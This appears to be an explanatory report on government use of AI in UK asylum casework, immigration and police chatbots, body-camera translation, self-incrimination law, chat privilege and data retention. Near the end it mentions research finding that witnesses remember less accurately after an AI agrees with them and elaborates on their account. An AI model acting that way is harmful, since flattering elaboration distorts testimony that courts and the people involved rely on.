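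Agencies should keep the original recording until every appeal is over, because without it nobody can show that the translation caused a contradiction. Few people should have access, since recordings of people describing torture are sensitive and applicants may fear who else will hear them.

The record should also state which passages a machine translated, and with which tool. A witness in a British asylum appeal in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to translate his letter from Arabic. The judge, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, noticed that it ended with the chatbot's offer to adapt the wording. The witness said his daughter had compared the two versions, which was a sensible check, and nobody argued that the evidence deserved less weight because of the AI translation, as Lee (2026) reports in *AA v SOSHD*. Without that leftover sentence, the tribunal might never have known that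 a machine had translated the letter.

Finally, no official should disbelieve someone solely because of machine-translated wording. Before relying on a contradiction, officials should have a qualified person check the original recording or text. A recording also addresses most of the concern governments may have that dishonest applicants would blame the software for every inconsistency, because an interpreter can check a disputed sentence in a few minutes and will sometimes find that the applicant did change their story.

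## What happens when AI summarises an asylum claim or answers an applicant's questions?

British asylum officials read AI summaries that applicants never see. These summaries can misstate an applicant's story even if the interpreter translated every word correctly.

The Home Office uses two AI tools on asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool for caseworkers, who might ask it whether the police in a country protect women from violent husbands. It then finds and summarises the Home Office's own notes on that country. Both tools run on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has since replaced it several times, so a newer model would probably make fewer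 mistakes.

Both are staff-facing tools, so the applicant can't rephrase a question, notice a strange answer or ask for a person instead.

### The pilot

The Home Office tested both tools between May and December 2024 and published the results in April 2025. In each pilot, some officials used the tool and a comparison group worked without it.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
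| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with / without | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

Technical specialists read every AI summary of an asylum interview before any official could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Even after this filtering, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six people if the figure comes from the 26 survey replies. Only 42% thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and some complained that it didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

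Nobody seems to have measured the policy search tool's accuracy directly. The evaluation reports that 79% of survey respondents were confident that the tool's answers matched the country notes and 5% were not, but respondents could be mistaken about this.

The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools. This is reassuring about good summaries, but it can't show what happens when an official relies on a bad one, because the specialists had already removed the bad ones. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. According to the evaluation, the pilots were also too small to test fully whether the summariser affected some groups of applicants more than others.

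### After the rollout

All asylum decision-makers got the policy search tool by July 2025 and the summariser from April 2026. On 20 April 2026, a minister told Parliament that the summariser had "not yet been rolled out operationally", according to *Asylum*, a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary answers. These accounts can both be true if the rollout began later that month.

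Open Rights Group and two MPs who questioned ministers on its behalf spent six months trying to find out how the Home Office was checking the tools. The group found that specialists had checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, and that a larger share of those checked failed than in the pilot. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses the tools, and hasn't listed either one in the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth reports that the Home Office says development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

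The Home Office hasn't published the results of its checks. The figures here come from Illingworth, who attributes them to a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, and from Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which takes them from the group's full report. According to these sources, specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 45 (22%) failed and 139 passed, leaving 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Counting only those 30 as failures lowers the rate to 15% of the 203 summaries.

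The pilot and the later test used different standards, so their results don't show whether the tool got worse. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Since the rollout, a summary fails only if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on that can't make it fail. Applying the pilot's standard to the later summaries might therefore have produced an even higher failure rate. But we don't know how the specialists chose the 203, and if they picked cases that looked difficult, the rate for all summaries would be lower.

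The 0.3% is also an estimate, because it assumes that every one of the roughly 17,500 asylum cases the Home Office handles each month produced a summary. If only a quarter did, specialists checked about 1.2% of summaries. A random sample of 203 would be large enough to roughly estimate the failure rate, but it would not catch errors in the other applicants' summaries. In the pilot, a specialist had read every summary first.

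Officials can report a bad summary by email, but the inbox received only seven reports in four months. The policy search tool gets even less scrutiny. A minister confirmed in August that specialists had stopped testing it.

### How a summary could change a decision

Suppose a Kurdish shopkeeper from Turkey tells the Home Office that police arrested him twice. They held him overnight in March. After a protest in May, they held him for three days and asked about his brother by name. He left the country three weeks later. The interviewer asks about the second arrest first, so the events appear out of order in the transcript.

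The summary could go wrong in several ways:

- **A dropped fact.** It leaves out the question about his brother. He now looks like one of many people whom the police picked up at a protest, and the official may decide that they have no particular interest in him.
- **A reordered timeline.** It places his departure three weeks after the first arrest. He then seems to have left Turkey before the second arrest could have happened.
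- **An invented inconsistency.** It merges the two arrests into one. The shopkeeper now appears to have claimed both that the police held him overnight and that they held him for three days.

An official who carefully rereads the whole transcript should catch all three errors. But someone who already believes there was one arrest may read "three days" on page 31 as a change of story. The dropped fact is harder to notice because nothing in the summary looks wrong. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that such omissions may affect outcomes in ways that are not transparent or predictable.

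The mistakes could also help an applicant, for instance if the summary hides a real contradiction. Neither the pilot nor the later checks show whether mistakes more often help or harm applicants.

A mistake about country policy can affect many applicants at once, such as when the search tool gives a misleading answer about Turkey. The tool summarises country notes that are already summaries of longer reports. But the notes are public, so a lawyer can compare a refusal letter with the original. The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited* reports a case where this happened. The Home Office refused the claim of a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced marriage and years of abuse. It based the refusal on a country note from July 2021, but the appeal judge found that nobody could locate such a note. There is no evidence that the policy search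 tool produced the reference, but the case shows that an official can sign a refusal that relies on a document nobody can find.

### Does the official still decide?

The Home Office responds that people decide claims and the tools only assist them. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, officials must read all the evidence before they decide, and quality checks include whether they considered every document. In the pilot interviews, no official thought the summary had influenced a decision.

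Neither tool grants or refuses claims, but it's much less certain that officials always work from the full transcript. The interviews with officials are weak evidence of this, because people are often bad at noticing what has influenced them. At the time of the last inspection, the target was to check the quality of only 2% of decisions, and a checker would struggle to tell whether an official had read the whole transcript or skimmed parts of it.

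The time saving is itself a reason for doubt, because officials may have read less of the transcript. Those with a summary spent 23 minutes less on it, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Someone who knows the outline of a story can read it faster without missing anything, so Illingworth goes too far in arguing that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. But the Home Office didn't measure whether these officials read faster or read less, and the difference matters a great deal to the applicant.

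Officials have good reasons to read less. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's report on asylum decisions between June and December 2025. It found that 84% of surveyed decision-makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, while 2% said quality. Most thought their targets were wrong, and managers had raised the targets in July 2025. In the year to May 2025, 42% of decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months in the job, so many of the people reading AI summaries have little experience of spotting what a summary has left out.

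The inspector also found serious problems that the summariser can't have caused, because most officials didn't have it yet. His team calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. Some interviewers had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had failed to explore important facts. Six of the 252 people who answered the survey question on AI had used the summariser, while 38 had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Inspectors found signs that staff had misused ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with this.

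The same findings support the best argument for the summariser. If tired officials already miss important facts, a decent summary might help them notice some, and an approved tool is safer than a caseworker pasting testimony into any available chatbot. A faster system would also spare applicants months of waiting, but there is little sign of one so far. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These changes may be unrelated to the tools, since the backlog had already shrunk and many staff had left.

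No published evidence identifies an asylum claim in which a faulty summary changed the outcome. But applicants who don't know that a summary exists are unlikely to complain about it, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that there are none.

### The right to correct the summary

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, examines both tools. UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and gives people the right to see data about themselves and have mistakes corrected. A summary of an asylum interview consists almost entirely of personal data. The opinion concludes that the Home Office breaks the law if the summaries are inaccurate, if it doesn't tell applicants that it will use the summary tool, or if it denies them access to the summary and so prevents them from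 correcting it.

The Home Office acknowledges that the tool produces some inaccurate summaries, and a minister wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told" about the AI. An applicant could ask for a copy of their data and find the summary in it, but few people ask for a document they don't know exists, and the Home Office can withhold data if releasing it would harm immigration control.

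The Home Office could reply that the transcript is the real record, that applicants can already correct it, and that the summary is only a working note. European case law, which British courts can still consider, gives this some support. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that people applying for Dutch residence permits had a right to the personal data in internal notes about them, but not to the officials' legal analysis. That ruling helps the Home Office protect an official's reasoning, but it is little help with a summary, which mostly restates what the applicant said about their own life.

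The lawyers' argument about fairness may matter more in practice. They think applicants have a right to know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims, to learn how it does so, and to receive the summaries. They also warn that a decision could be unlawful if the official relied on a summary that left out something relevant. Both arguments concern the summary's effect on the decision, so they apply even if the summary is called a working note.

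This is advice for a campaigning organisation, not a court judgment, and the lawyers had to work from public information. They assumed, for example, that users of the policy search tool could not trace an answer to its source, but in the pilot, users got sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. The criticism about tracing sources applies much better to the summariser.

Showing applicants the summary would be a simple way to catch errors. The shopkeeper would see at once that it had merged his two arrests into one. Applicants would need the summary in a language they read, and some would try to improve their story as well as correct it, but the official could settle any dispute by checking the transcript.

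### Will the borders inspector investigate?

The law that created Tuckett's office lets it examine how the Home Office makes decisions and what its country information contains, so it can inspect both tools. In March 2026, the legal opinion called for an inspection. Tuckett's report in June gave AI a single paragraph, describing its use as "in its infancy" and the reliability of approved tools as varied. The inspectors finished their work before the summariser's full rollout.

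No independent body had inspected the tools by 12 October 2026, and Open Rights Group was asking the Home Office to request an inspection. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because it considers the tools to be at an early stage, even though every asylum caseworker already has them.

Outsiders can't easily check the summariser themselves. The Home Office hasn't published its prompt and refused a request for information about how it evaluated the pilots. The UK's information regulator upheld that refusal on 8 June 2026, accepting that the material concerned policy still in development and information given in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

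### Emma and Kamu

Some immigration agencies also run assistants that applicants use themselves. US Citizenship and Immigration Services launched Emma on its website in 2015. Emma answers questions in English or Spanish, usually with a short explanation and a link to a form or page. Kamu, the Finnish Immigration Service's chatbot, started in 2018 and answers general questions about residence permits, citizenship and asylum. Both agencies also offer chat with staff for questions the software can't answer.

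The two assistants explain procedures, but they don't give legal advice or predict whether a claim will succeed, though applicants probably care most about those questions. This is sensible, since a wrong prediction could persuade someone with a strong claim to give up. But these limits also mean that the shopkeeper could learn which form to fill in without learning that the question about his brother might be the most important part of his case.

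Omissions are a bigger risk than wrong answers, as with benefits assistants, because applicants can check what Emma says against the linked pages. In the United States, people generally have to apply for asylum within a year of arriving. Someone who asks Emma which form to use could get the right form but miss the deadline if the answer doesn't mention it and they don't read the instructions in time.

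The agency has no obvious reason to hide that deadline, but it has more reason to keep quiet about rights that create work for it or expose its mistakes. An applicant in the United States can request a copy of their immigration file, and can ask a federal court to order a decision when the agency has delayed too long. An applicant in Finland can appeal against a refusal to an administrative court, often with free legal help. Agencies publish much of this information, so an assistant may well give it to applicants who ask directly, but many don't know enough to ask.

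No one seems to have published a test of whether Emma or Kamu mentions these rights unprompted. Anyone could run one, because both assistants are open to the public. A tester could write, "You refused my application. What should I do now?" and record whether the reply mentions an appeal, its time limit and independent legal help, or only explains how to apply again.

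## When does talking to a police AI count as being questioned?

Someone who writes to a police chatbot risks saying too much, because officers can read the chat and may use it as evidence. American police have to warn people of their rights only before questioning them in custody, so a person typing at home gets no such warning. No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's questions count as police questioning.

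### What police now put before the public

In November 2025, Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched Bobbi, a chatbot for non-emergency questions. It uses the same information as the forces' call handlers, and passes the chat to a human operator if it can't answer or the person asks for one. People can't use it to report a crime. According to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025), anything people share "will remain confidential" and the forces won't use it elsewhere. That promise doesn't protect someone who admits an offence, because the same forces would investigate the offence.

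Humberside Police is also trying Bobbi, as Barber (2026) reports in *Humberside Police trials AI assistant Bobbi for non-emergency questions*. Essex has its own version, Agent Bobbi, with a more explicit privacy notice that lists the investigation and prosecution of crime among the purposes for which the force may use personal data from chats (Essex Police, 2026). Staff and approved suppliers can read chats if they have a legitimate reason, and the force may share chats where the law allows. It keeps a chat for 12 months if the bot only gave advice, but for seven years if a human operator resolved it. A chat that mentions an offence is probably more likely to reach an operator, and so to be kept for seven years.

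American police forces have mostly used AI to answer phone calls. La Mesa, California, started using a voice assistant on its non-emergency line in July 2026 (KGTV, *La Mesa Police launch AI assistant for non-emergency calls*, 2026). Colorado Springs followed in September (Smith, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*, 2026), and Boulder announced an agent called Ashley in October (*Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026). An emergency call centre in Lake County, Indiana, had by then routed more than 35,000 calls to an AI call taker (CBS News, *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, 2026).

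Britain is introducing AI on its non-emergency police number, 101, to redirect callers who need another service. About 4 million of the 20 million calls a year are from such callers (Baldock, 2026, *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls*). The government is also paying for AI that transcribes 101 and emergency calls and links crime reports. Police already record these calls, but officers can search a transcript for a name or an admission much faster than they can listen to recordings.

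Translation on body cameras has spread quickly as well. Axon, the leading American supplier of these cameras, sells a tool that covers more than 50 languages. Police in Virginia Beach adopted it in December 2025 (Virginia Beach Police Department, *VBPD Launches Cutting-Edge Communication Technology that Strengthens Community Safety*, 2025). Delaware's state police started using it in November (Peters, *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*, 2026), and Stockton in California put it on more than 300 cameras in May 2026 (Stocktonia, *Stockton police roll out live AI language translation software for body cameras*, 2026). Axon explains on its product page, *Real-Time Translation*, that the camera saves every translation in its video and transcripts so that human translators can check it. The person speaking may not realise that the translations are saved.

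AI is rarer in custody and formal interviews. Police in Gloucestershire have tried AI transcription in custody settings, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Chatbots that take a first account from witnesses are still mainly a proposal, according to the psychologists May and Milne (2026), in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*

### The right against self-incrimination

The right against self-incrimination stops the state from forcing people to give testimony that helps convict them. People can still confess voluntarily, so most of the court cases are about what counts as force.

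In the United States, the right to silence comes from the Fifth Amendment. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court held that police questioning in custody is inherently coercive, so officers must first tell suspects that they may stay silent, that the police can use their words against them, and that they can have a lawyer. The rule applies only to interrogation in custody. Custody means arrest or something close to it. Interrogation includes direct questions and anything else police say or do that they should know is reasonably likely to draw an incriminating reply.

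Marshall Murphy was on probation in Minnesota, not in custody, when he confessed to a rape and murder. He had to attend a treatment programme and be truthful with his probation officer "in all matters", as LexPlug's *Minnesota v. Murphy* recounts. He told a treatment counsellor about the crimes, which he had committed years before. The counsellor told the probation officer, who asked him about them at a meeting in her office, and he admitted them. In 1984 the US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the confession. A person on probation has to claim the right to silence, and the officer doesn't have to give Miranda warnings, according to the federal courts' column *The Privilege Against Self-Incrimination and Supervision*. But if the state threatens to revoke someone's probation for staying silent, their answers count as compelled.

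In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), an undercover agent posing as a fellow prisoner asked Lloyd Perkins whether he had ever killed anyone, and Perkins described a murder. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the agent didn't have to give a Miranda warning, because a suspect who thinks he is talking to another inmate feels no pressure from a "police-dominated atmosphere" (judgment reproduced by Alexi, a legal research site). Justice Brennan agreed about Miranda but thought the deception raised a separate question of due process, while Justice Marshall dissented because Perkins was in custody (Levy 1992, *Illinois v. Perkins*). Police generally can't use the technique on someone already indicted for the crime they are asking about, according to Police Magazine.

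*Estelle v. Smith* (1981) is closer to the problem of dual loyalty, because a psychiatrist who began as a neutral examiner became a witness for the state. A Texas judge ordered a psychiatric examination to find out whether Ernest Smith, who faced a murder charge, was fit to stand trial. The psychiatrist talked to Smith in jail for about 90 minutes. He later testified at the sentencing hearing that Smith would remain dangerous, and the jury chose the death penalty. The Supreme Court threw out the sentence, partly because nobody had warned Smith that the prosecution could use his words against him at sentencing.

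In Europe, the right not to incriminate yourself is part of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Saunders v. UK* (1996), government inspectors had questioned Ernest Saunders, the former head of Guinness, about a takeover. The law required him to answer, and he could have gone to prison for refusing. Prosecutors then read his answers to the jury. The European Court of Human Rights found that this made the trial unfair, though it didn't object to the inquiry. The protection covers what a person is made to say, but not breath samples or documents that already exist.

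The European court was also much less tolerant of planted informants. In *Allan v. UK* (2002), a murder suspect had refused to answer police questions. The police put an informant in his cell with instructions to "push him for what you can". The court held that the informant's persistent prompting was equivalent to interrogation and undermined the suspect's choice to stay silent.

Another difference that matters for chatbots is that police in England, unlike those in the United States, have to caution anyone they have grounds to suspect of an offence before asking them about it, even if that person is free to leave.

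### A free person tells a chatbot about an offence

Suppose a man asks Bobbi how to find the owner of a parked car he hit last night. He adds that he had drunk five pints before driving home.

In the United States, it's settled that nobody has to warn him, because he isn't in custody, and that prosecutors can use the message if they can prove he wrote it. English courts would usually admit it too, because he volunteered it before the police had any reason to suspect him.

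The next message is harder because the force now has grounds to suspect drink-driving. A human operator who took over and asked how much he had drunk should caution him first. In *Ibrahim and Others v. UK* (2016), officers were interviewing a man as a witness when he began to incriminate himself. A senior officer told them to carry on without a caution, and the European Court of Human Rights found that the man's trial was unfair.

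If Bobbi asks the same question, the man is just as exposed. A court should probably treat it as the force's question, since the force chose the software and can read the answer. But this is an inference, because the English rules were written with human investigators in mind, and the force could argue that no suspicion prompted the question and that the software asks everyone the same things. The simplest solution would be to stop the chatbot from asking follow-up questions about a user's own offences.

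### A detainee uses a custody tablet

Suppose police arrest a woman and give her a tablet that explains her rights, takes her meal order and asks about her health.

If the tablet asks, "What happened tonight?", American courts would very likely require a Miranda warning. She is in custody, the question invites an incriminating answer, and she knows that the tablet belongs to the police, whereas Perkins didn't know that the agent worked for them. No court has ruled on this for a chatbot, but the conclusion follows closely from the rules for officers. If she orders lunch and adds unprompted that she only hit him once, she has volunteered the statement. Courts normally admit such remarks when an officer hears them, and it's hard to see why a tablet would be different.

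The health questions are less clear. The police need to know whether she has taken drugs, because she could die in the cell, but a truthful answer might also help convict her. American courts allow some routine questions at booking without a warning. *Estelle v. Smith* suggests that the state can't collect an answer for one purpose and then use it for a much more damaging one without warning the person first. But that case involved a court-ordered examination and a death sentence, so applying it to a screening question on a tablet is also an inference.

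The police could also disguise the software. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) covers a company that offers AI personas to American police departments. If police used such a persona to pose as another prisoner on a jail messaging system, American courts might allow the evidence under *Perkins*, at least if the suspect had not yet been charged. But judges might take Brennan's worry about deception more seriously than they did in 1990, because software could gain the trust of everyone in the jail at once, while an undercover agent can work on only a few suspects. In Europe, courts would probably exclude the evidence under *Allan* if the woman had already refused to answer questions.

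Prisoners serving a sentence may have less protection than people in a police cell. In *Howes v. Fields* (2012), the US Supreme Court decided that imprisonment alone isn't custody under *Miranda*, so a question on a prison tablet wouldn't always need a warning.

### A person has to answer an agency's bot

Finally, suppose a man on probation has to check in with a voice bot every week and answer its questions truthfully. The bot asks whether he has used drugs.

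American law is settled on questioning by human probation officers. Under *Murphy*, a person on probation has to claim the right to silence, and if he answers instead, prosecutors can usually use what he said. In a later Supreme Court case about interviews before sentencing, the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* argued that officers don't have to remind people of the right. A similar rule applies to tax returns. In *Garner v. United States* (1976), a man had reported gambling income on his tax returns, and prosecutors used them to help convict him of a gambling conspiracy. The Court held that he should have claimed the right on the returns.

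A bot could make it impossible for someone on probation to claim the right against self-incrimination. They can tell a probation officer "I'd rather not answer that", but the software might accept only yes or no and record anything else as a missed check-in. If missed check-ins can send them to prison, their lawyer could argue that the state has penalised silence, which is the exception in *Murphy*. This is a good argument, but no court appears to have tested it.

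Under *Saunders*, prosecutors in Europe can't build a criminal case on answers a person had to give under threat of punishment, though the agency may still be able to use those answers to work out a tax bill or stop a benefit. One exception is *O'Halloran and Francis v. UK* (2007), in which the European court let Britain punish car owners who refuse to say who was driving. It's therefore uncertain how much an agency could make people tell a bot. Whether the agency may pass the answers to the police depends separately on data-sharing law.

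### Can someone consent through translation software?

Police often search cars without a warrant because the driver agrees. In the United States, prosecutors must then show that the driver understood the request and agreed freely. The leading case on translation software is *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), from the federal district court in Kansas.

A state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora at about 3 a.m. in September 2017 because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and showed him the Spanish. The trooper testified that he asked, "Can I search the car?" When someone later entered this phrase, Google Translate produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and translated that back as "Can I find the car". The transcript records Cruz-Zamora's reply as "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." The trooper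 found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

The judge excluded the drugs. By one interpreter's count, Cruz-Zamora had said nine times that he didn't understand, and there was no record of what the trooper had typed, so nobody could establish what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to. He also testified that he hadn't known he could tell the trooper to stop.

Prosecutors argued that the court should admit the evidence anyway, because the trooper had relied on the software in good faith. The judge thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask a driver's name or destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had better options. A live interpreter was available, although the trooper didn't know it.

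Other courts have been more favorable to the police. In *Salas Antuna*, a 2017 Texas case, an officer used almost the same Spanish phrase, and the judge accepted that the officer had reasonably relied on the software. But that officer had first asked in English while pointing at the boot, and the driver had opened it. The legal blog post *Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* describes a 2021 Pennsylvania case, *Ramirez-Mendoza*, in which the judge rejected consent obtained through Google Translate but upheld the search on another ground.

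Today's tools should avoid much of what went wrong in Kansas. A current model is far more likely to use the right Spanish verb, and Axon's cameras record both sides of the conversation. As the tools improve, judges will probably find it more reasonable for officers to trust them. That makes the recording more important, because a driver who misunderstood will need it to prove the mistake.

Even a perfect translation wouldn't tell drivers that they can refuse. American police don't have to tell anyone this, but a newcomer from a country where nobody refuses the police is less likely to know it. Some forces seem to treat the tool as a stopgap. Vancouver's will use it "when a quick translation is needed", according to the Vancouver Police Department's *New VPD technology enhances public safety brings future of policing to Vancouver* (2026). But in Stockton, an Axon representative said that it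 removes the need for an interpreter.

### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

A legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court, such as those with their lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. He believed his ruling was the first of its kind in the country.

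Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. Rakoff gave three reasons why they weren't privileged:

- Claude isn't a lawyer.
- The conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government authorities.
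- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from his lawyers when he wrote to Claude, since they hadn't told him to use it, and Claude itself says that it can't give formal legal advice.

Rakoff found the third point harder to decide than the others, and suggested that the result might have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. He also ruled that the separate protection for material lawyers prepare for trial did not apply, because Heppner had acted on his own.

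Nobody made Heppner write anything, so the ruling wasn't about self-incrimination, but it matters for people who can't afford a lawyer and ask a chatbot instead. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and a threat to the legal help AI can provide. They point out that it could take privilege away from a defendant who uses an AI translator. American courts generally protect what a client tells a lawyer through a human interpreter, but a defendant who speaks only Dari could lose that protection by using an app instead. Rakoff didn't consider translation, though, and a client whose lawyer recommended the app would have a better argument for privilege.

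The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on the ground that using a chatbot is more like talking to a third person than writing private notes. Rakoff also cites the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that privileges depend on a "trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline. Courts are also wary of new privileges because each one keeps relevant evidence out of court.

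Other courts may limit *Heppner*. In a civil case in Michigan, another federal court protected the ChatGPT use of someone who had no lawyer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts that result with Rakoff's ruling in *Heppner*, but people who represent themselves do their own trial preparation, which helps reconcile the two. *Heppner* also left open whether the result would change with a private AI system or a stricter privacy policy. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning reaches some business chatbots too. More Americans are having their chats read out in court, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

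A new privilege for AI conversations would probably do little for people who use a government assistant. Someone who asks an agency's chatbot how to fight the agency's penalty has told the agency their plan, just as someone who confesses to Bobbi has told the police. These users would need a rule that limits what the agency can do with the conversation.

### The police case

Police forces have a good reason to offer these tools, because some victims can't or won't phone. Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026) describes a young person who wrote to Bobbi during a domestic incident because it wasn't safe to speak. A human operator took over and sent officers. The forces say Bobbi flags at least one high-risk incident every day, and on average two cases of violence against women and girls. They haven't said how many of these are false alarms,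 or how many serious cases Bobbi misses.

Bobbi also saves staff time, though it's unclear how much. It has about 200 conversations a day and resolves 45% of them without staff, which would be about 33,000 a year. The forces put the benefit at the equivalent of 14,000 contacts a year, so they may be assuming many of these people wouldn't have phoned otherwise.

Translation can help victims just as much. Stockton's only Arabic-speaking officer has sometimes driven across town to interpret for colleagues. In Bhopal, India, police reportedly used ChatGPT to translate a Tanzanian student's account into Hindi after rescuing her from a house where she said she had been confined and assaulted. They arrested two men, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Enters Bhopal Rape Probe* (2026), but it's unclear from the reports whether anyone checked the translation. The police were sensible to use whatever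 was available to understand her quickly. For a trial, a qualified interpreter should take her account again, because a defence lawyer could use a mistranslation to make her look unreliable.

A chatbot can also damage a truthful account. In ongoing research, May and Milne report that people remember events less accurately after talking to an AI that agrees with them and elaborates on what they say. A police assistant should therefore get a frightened witness to a trained interviewer quickly, without asking for the whole story first.

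Evidence that people give freely is valuable too. A confession can spare a victim from testifying or clear someone the police wrongly suspect, and the law has never required officers to ignore what a person chooses to tell them.

A legal warning on the opening screen would be fairer to people who might confess, but it could frighten off victims. The software could instead show the warning only when users begin to describe an offence of their own. Some victims would still see it, because they have to admit an offence to explain what happened, such as buying drugs from the man who attacked them. Police could promise not to pursue minor offences that victims disclose, but a chatbot shouldn't make that promise unless prosecutors have agreed to keep it.

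## Who else can see what people tell a government assistant?

Unlike Bobbi, GOV.UK Chat belongs to a department that can't arrest or deport anyone. But the department keeps what people type for a year, and other agencies may be able to get it. Its privacy notice sets some limits, but even the American law on the confidentiality of tax records, which is much stronger, failed to protect more than 40,000 people in August 2025.

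### From the phone to the log

If a student asks GOV.UK Chat, "My visa ran out ten days ago. Can I still extend it?", the filter lets the question through because it contains no email address or card number. The software then saves the question to a database before sending it to the language model, according to the transparency record from the Government Digital Service (GDS). A later check is meant to withhold any answer that contains personal data, but it runs after the question has been saved.

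The Government Digital Service's terms and conditions for the chatbot also bar users from entering any personal data. The student may not realise that the question breaks this rule, because it contains no name. But a code links the question to the student's login, which probably makes it personal data.

Members of the AI team at the Government Digital Service (GDS) can read users' questions if they have permission. They use an admin tool to check the quality of answers and look for malicious use, and the tool logs their access. They also analyse conversations in Google's BigQuery. Amazon hosts the database, and both companies handle the data on GDS's behalf.

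It's less clear when another agency could see it. In the privacy notice of October 2025, the Government Digital Service promises to share data only if the law requires it, "for example, by court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime". This could mean that GDS shares a conversation only when a law or a court compels it to, or that it can also share one whenever that would help prevent a crime. Knowingly overstaying a visa is a crime in Britain, so under the second interpretation the Home Office could ask for the student's question.

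UK data protection law sometimes lets public bodies share people's data to prevent crime or collect tax, but doesn't require them to. They can do this without telling the person if telling them would defeat the purpose. GDS had no data-sharing agreements for the chatbot in October 2025, so it had no routine way to pass chats to the Home Office. Nothing suggests that GDS has given the Home Office anyone's chats.

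The Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote the October notice for people testing the chatbot on iPhones and has probably revised it since. Its landing page now describes the chatbot as available to all users of the app, and *Self-employed*, a Freelance Informer article published after the launch, quotes slightly different wording. According to the article, the twelve-month period hasn't changed, but GDS can share data with other departments to monitor for dangerous or malicious use, which would go further than the October notice.

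GDS can also change the rules for data it already holds. Under the October notice, any change applies to users and their data immediately, and GDS only has to take "reasonable steps" to tell people if the change affects how it handles their personal data.

Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order covered new conversations until September.

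Public records laws might also let outsiders see what people tell a government assistant. In 2025, *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Members of the public have more protection than a minister, because the law exempts most personal data about private individuals. A department could still release chats after removing names, but the remaining details, such as a rare visa and a small town, might be enough to identify someone.

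### What America.gov promises

America.gov looks more private because it needs no account. A notice above the chat says the AI companies "do not retain your prompts or responses", according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). The site may keep its answers for up to two hours to reuse them if someone asks the same thing. It stores them under a hash, a code calculated from the question, instead of the question itself. A hash is hard to turn back into text, but someone who guessed the question's exact wording could check whether it matched.

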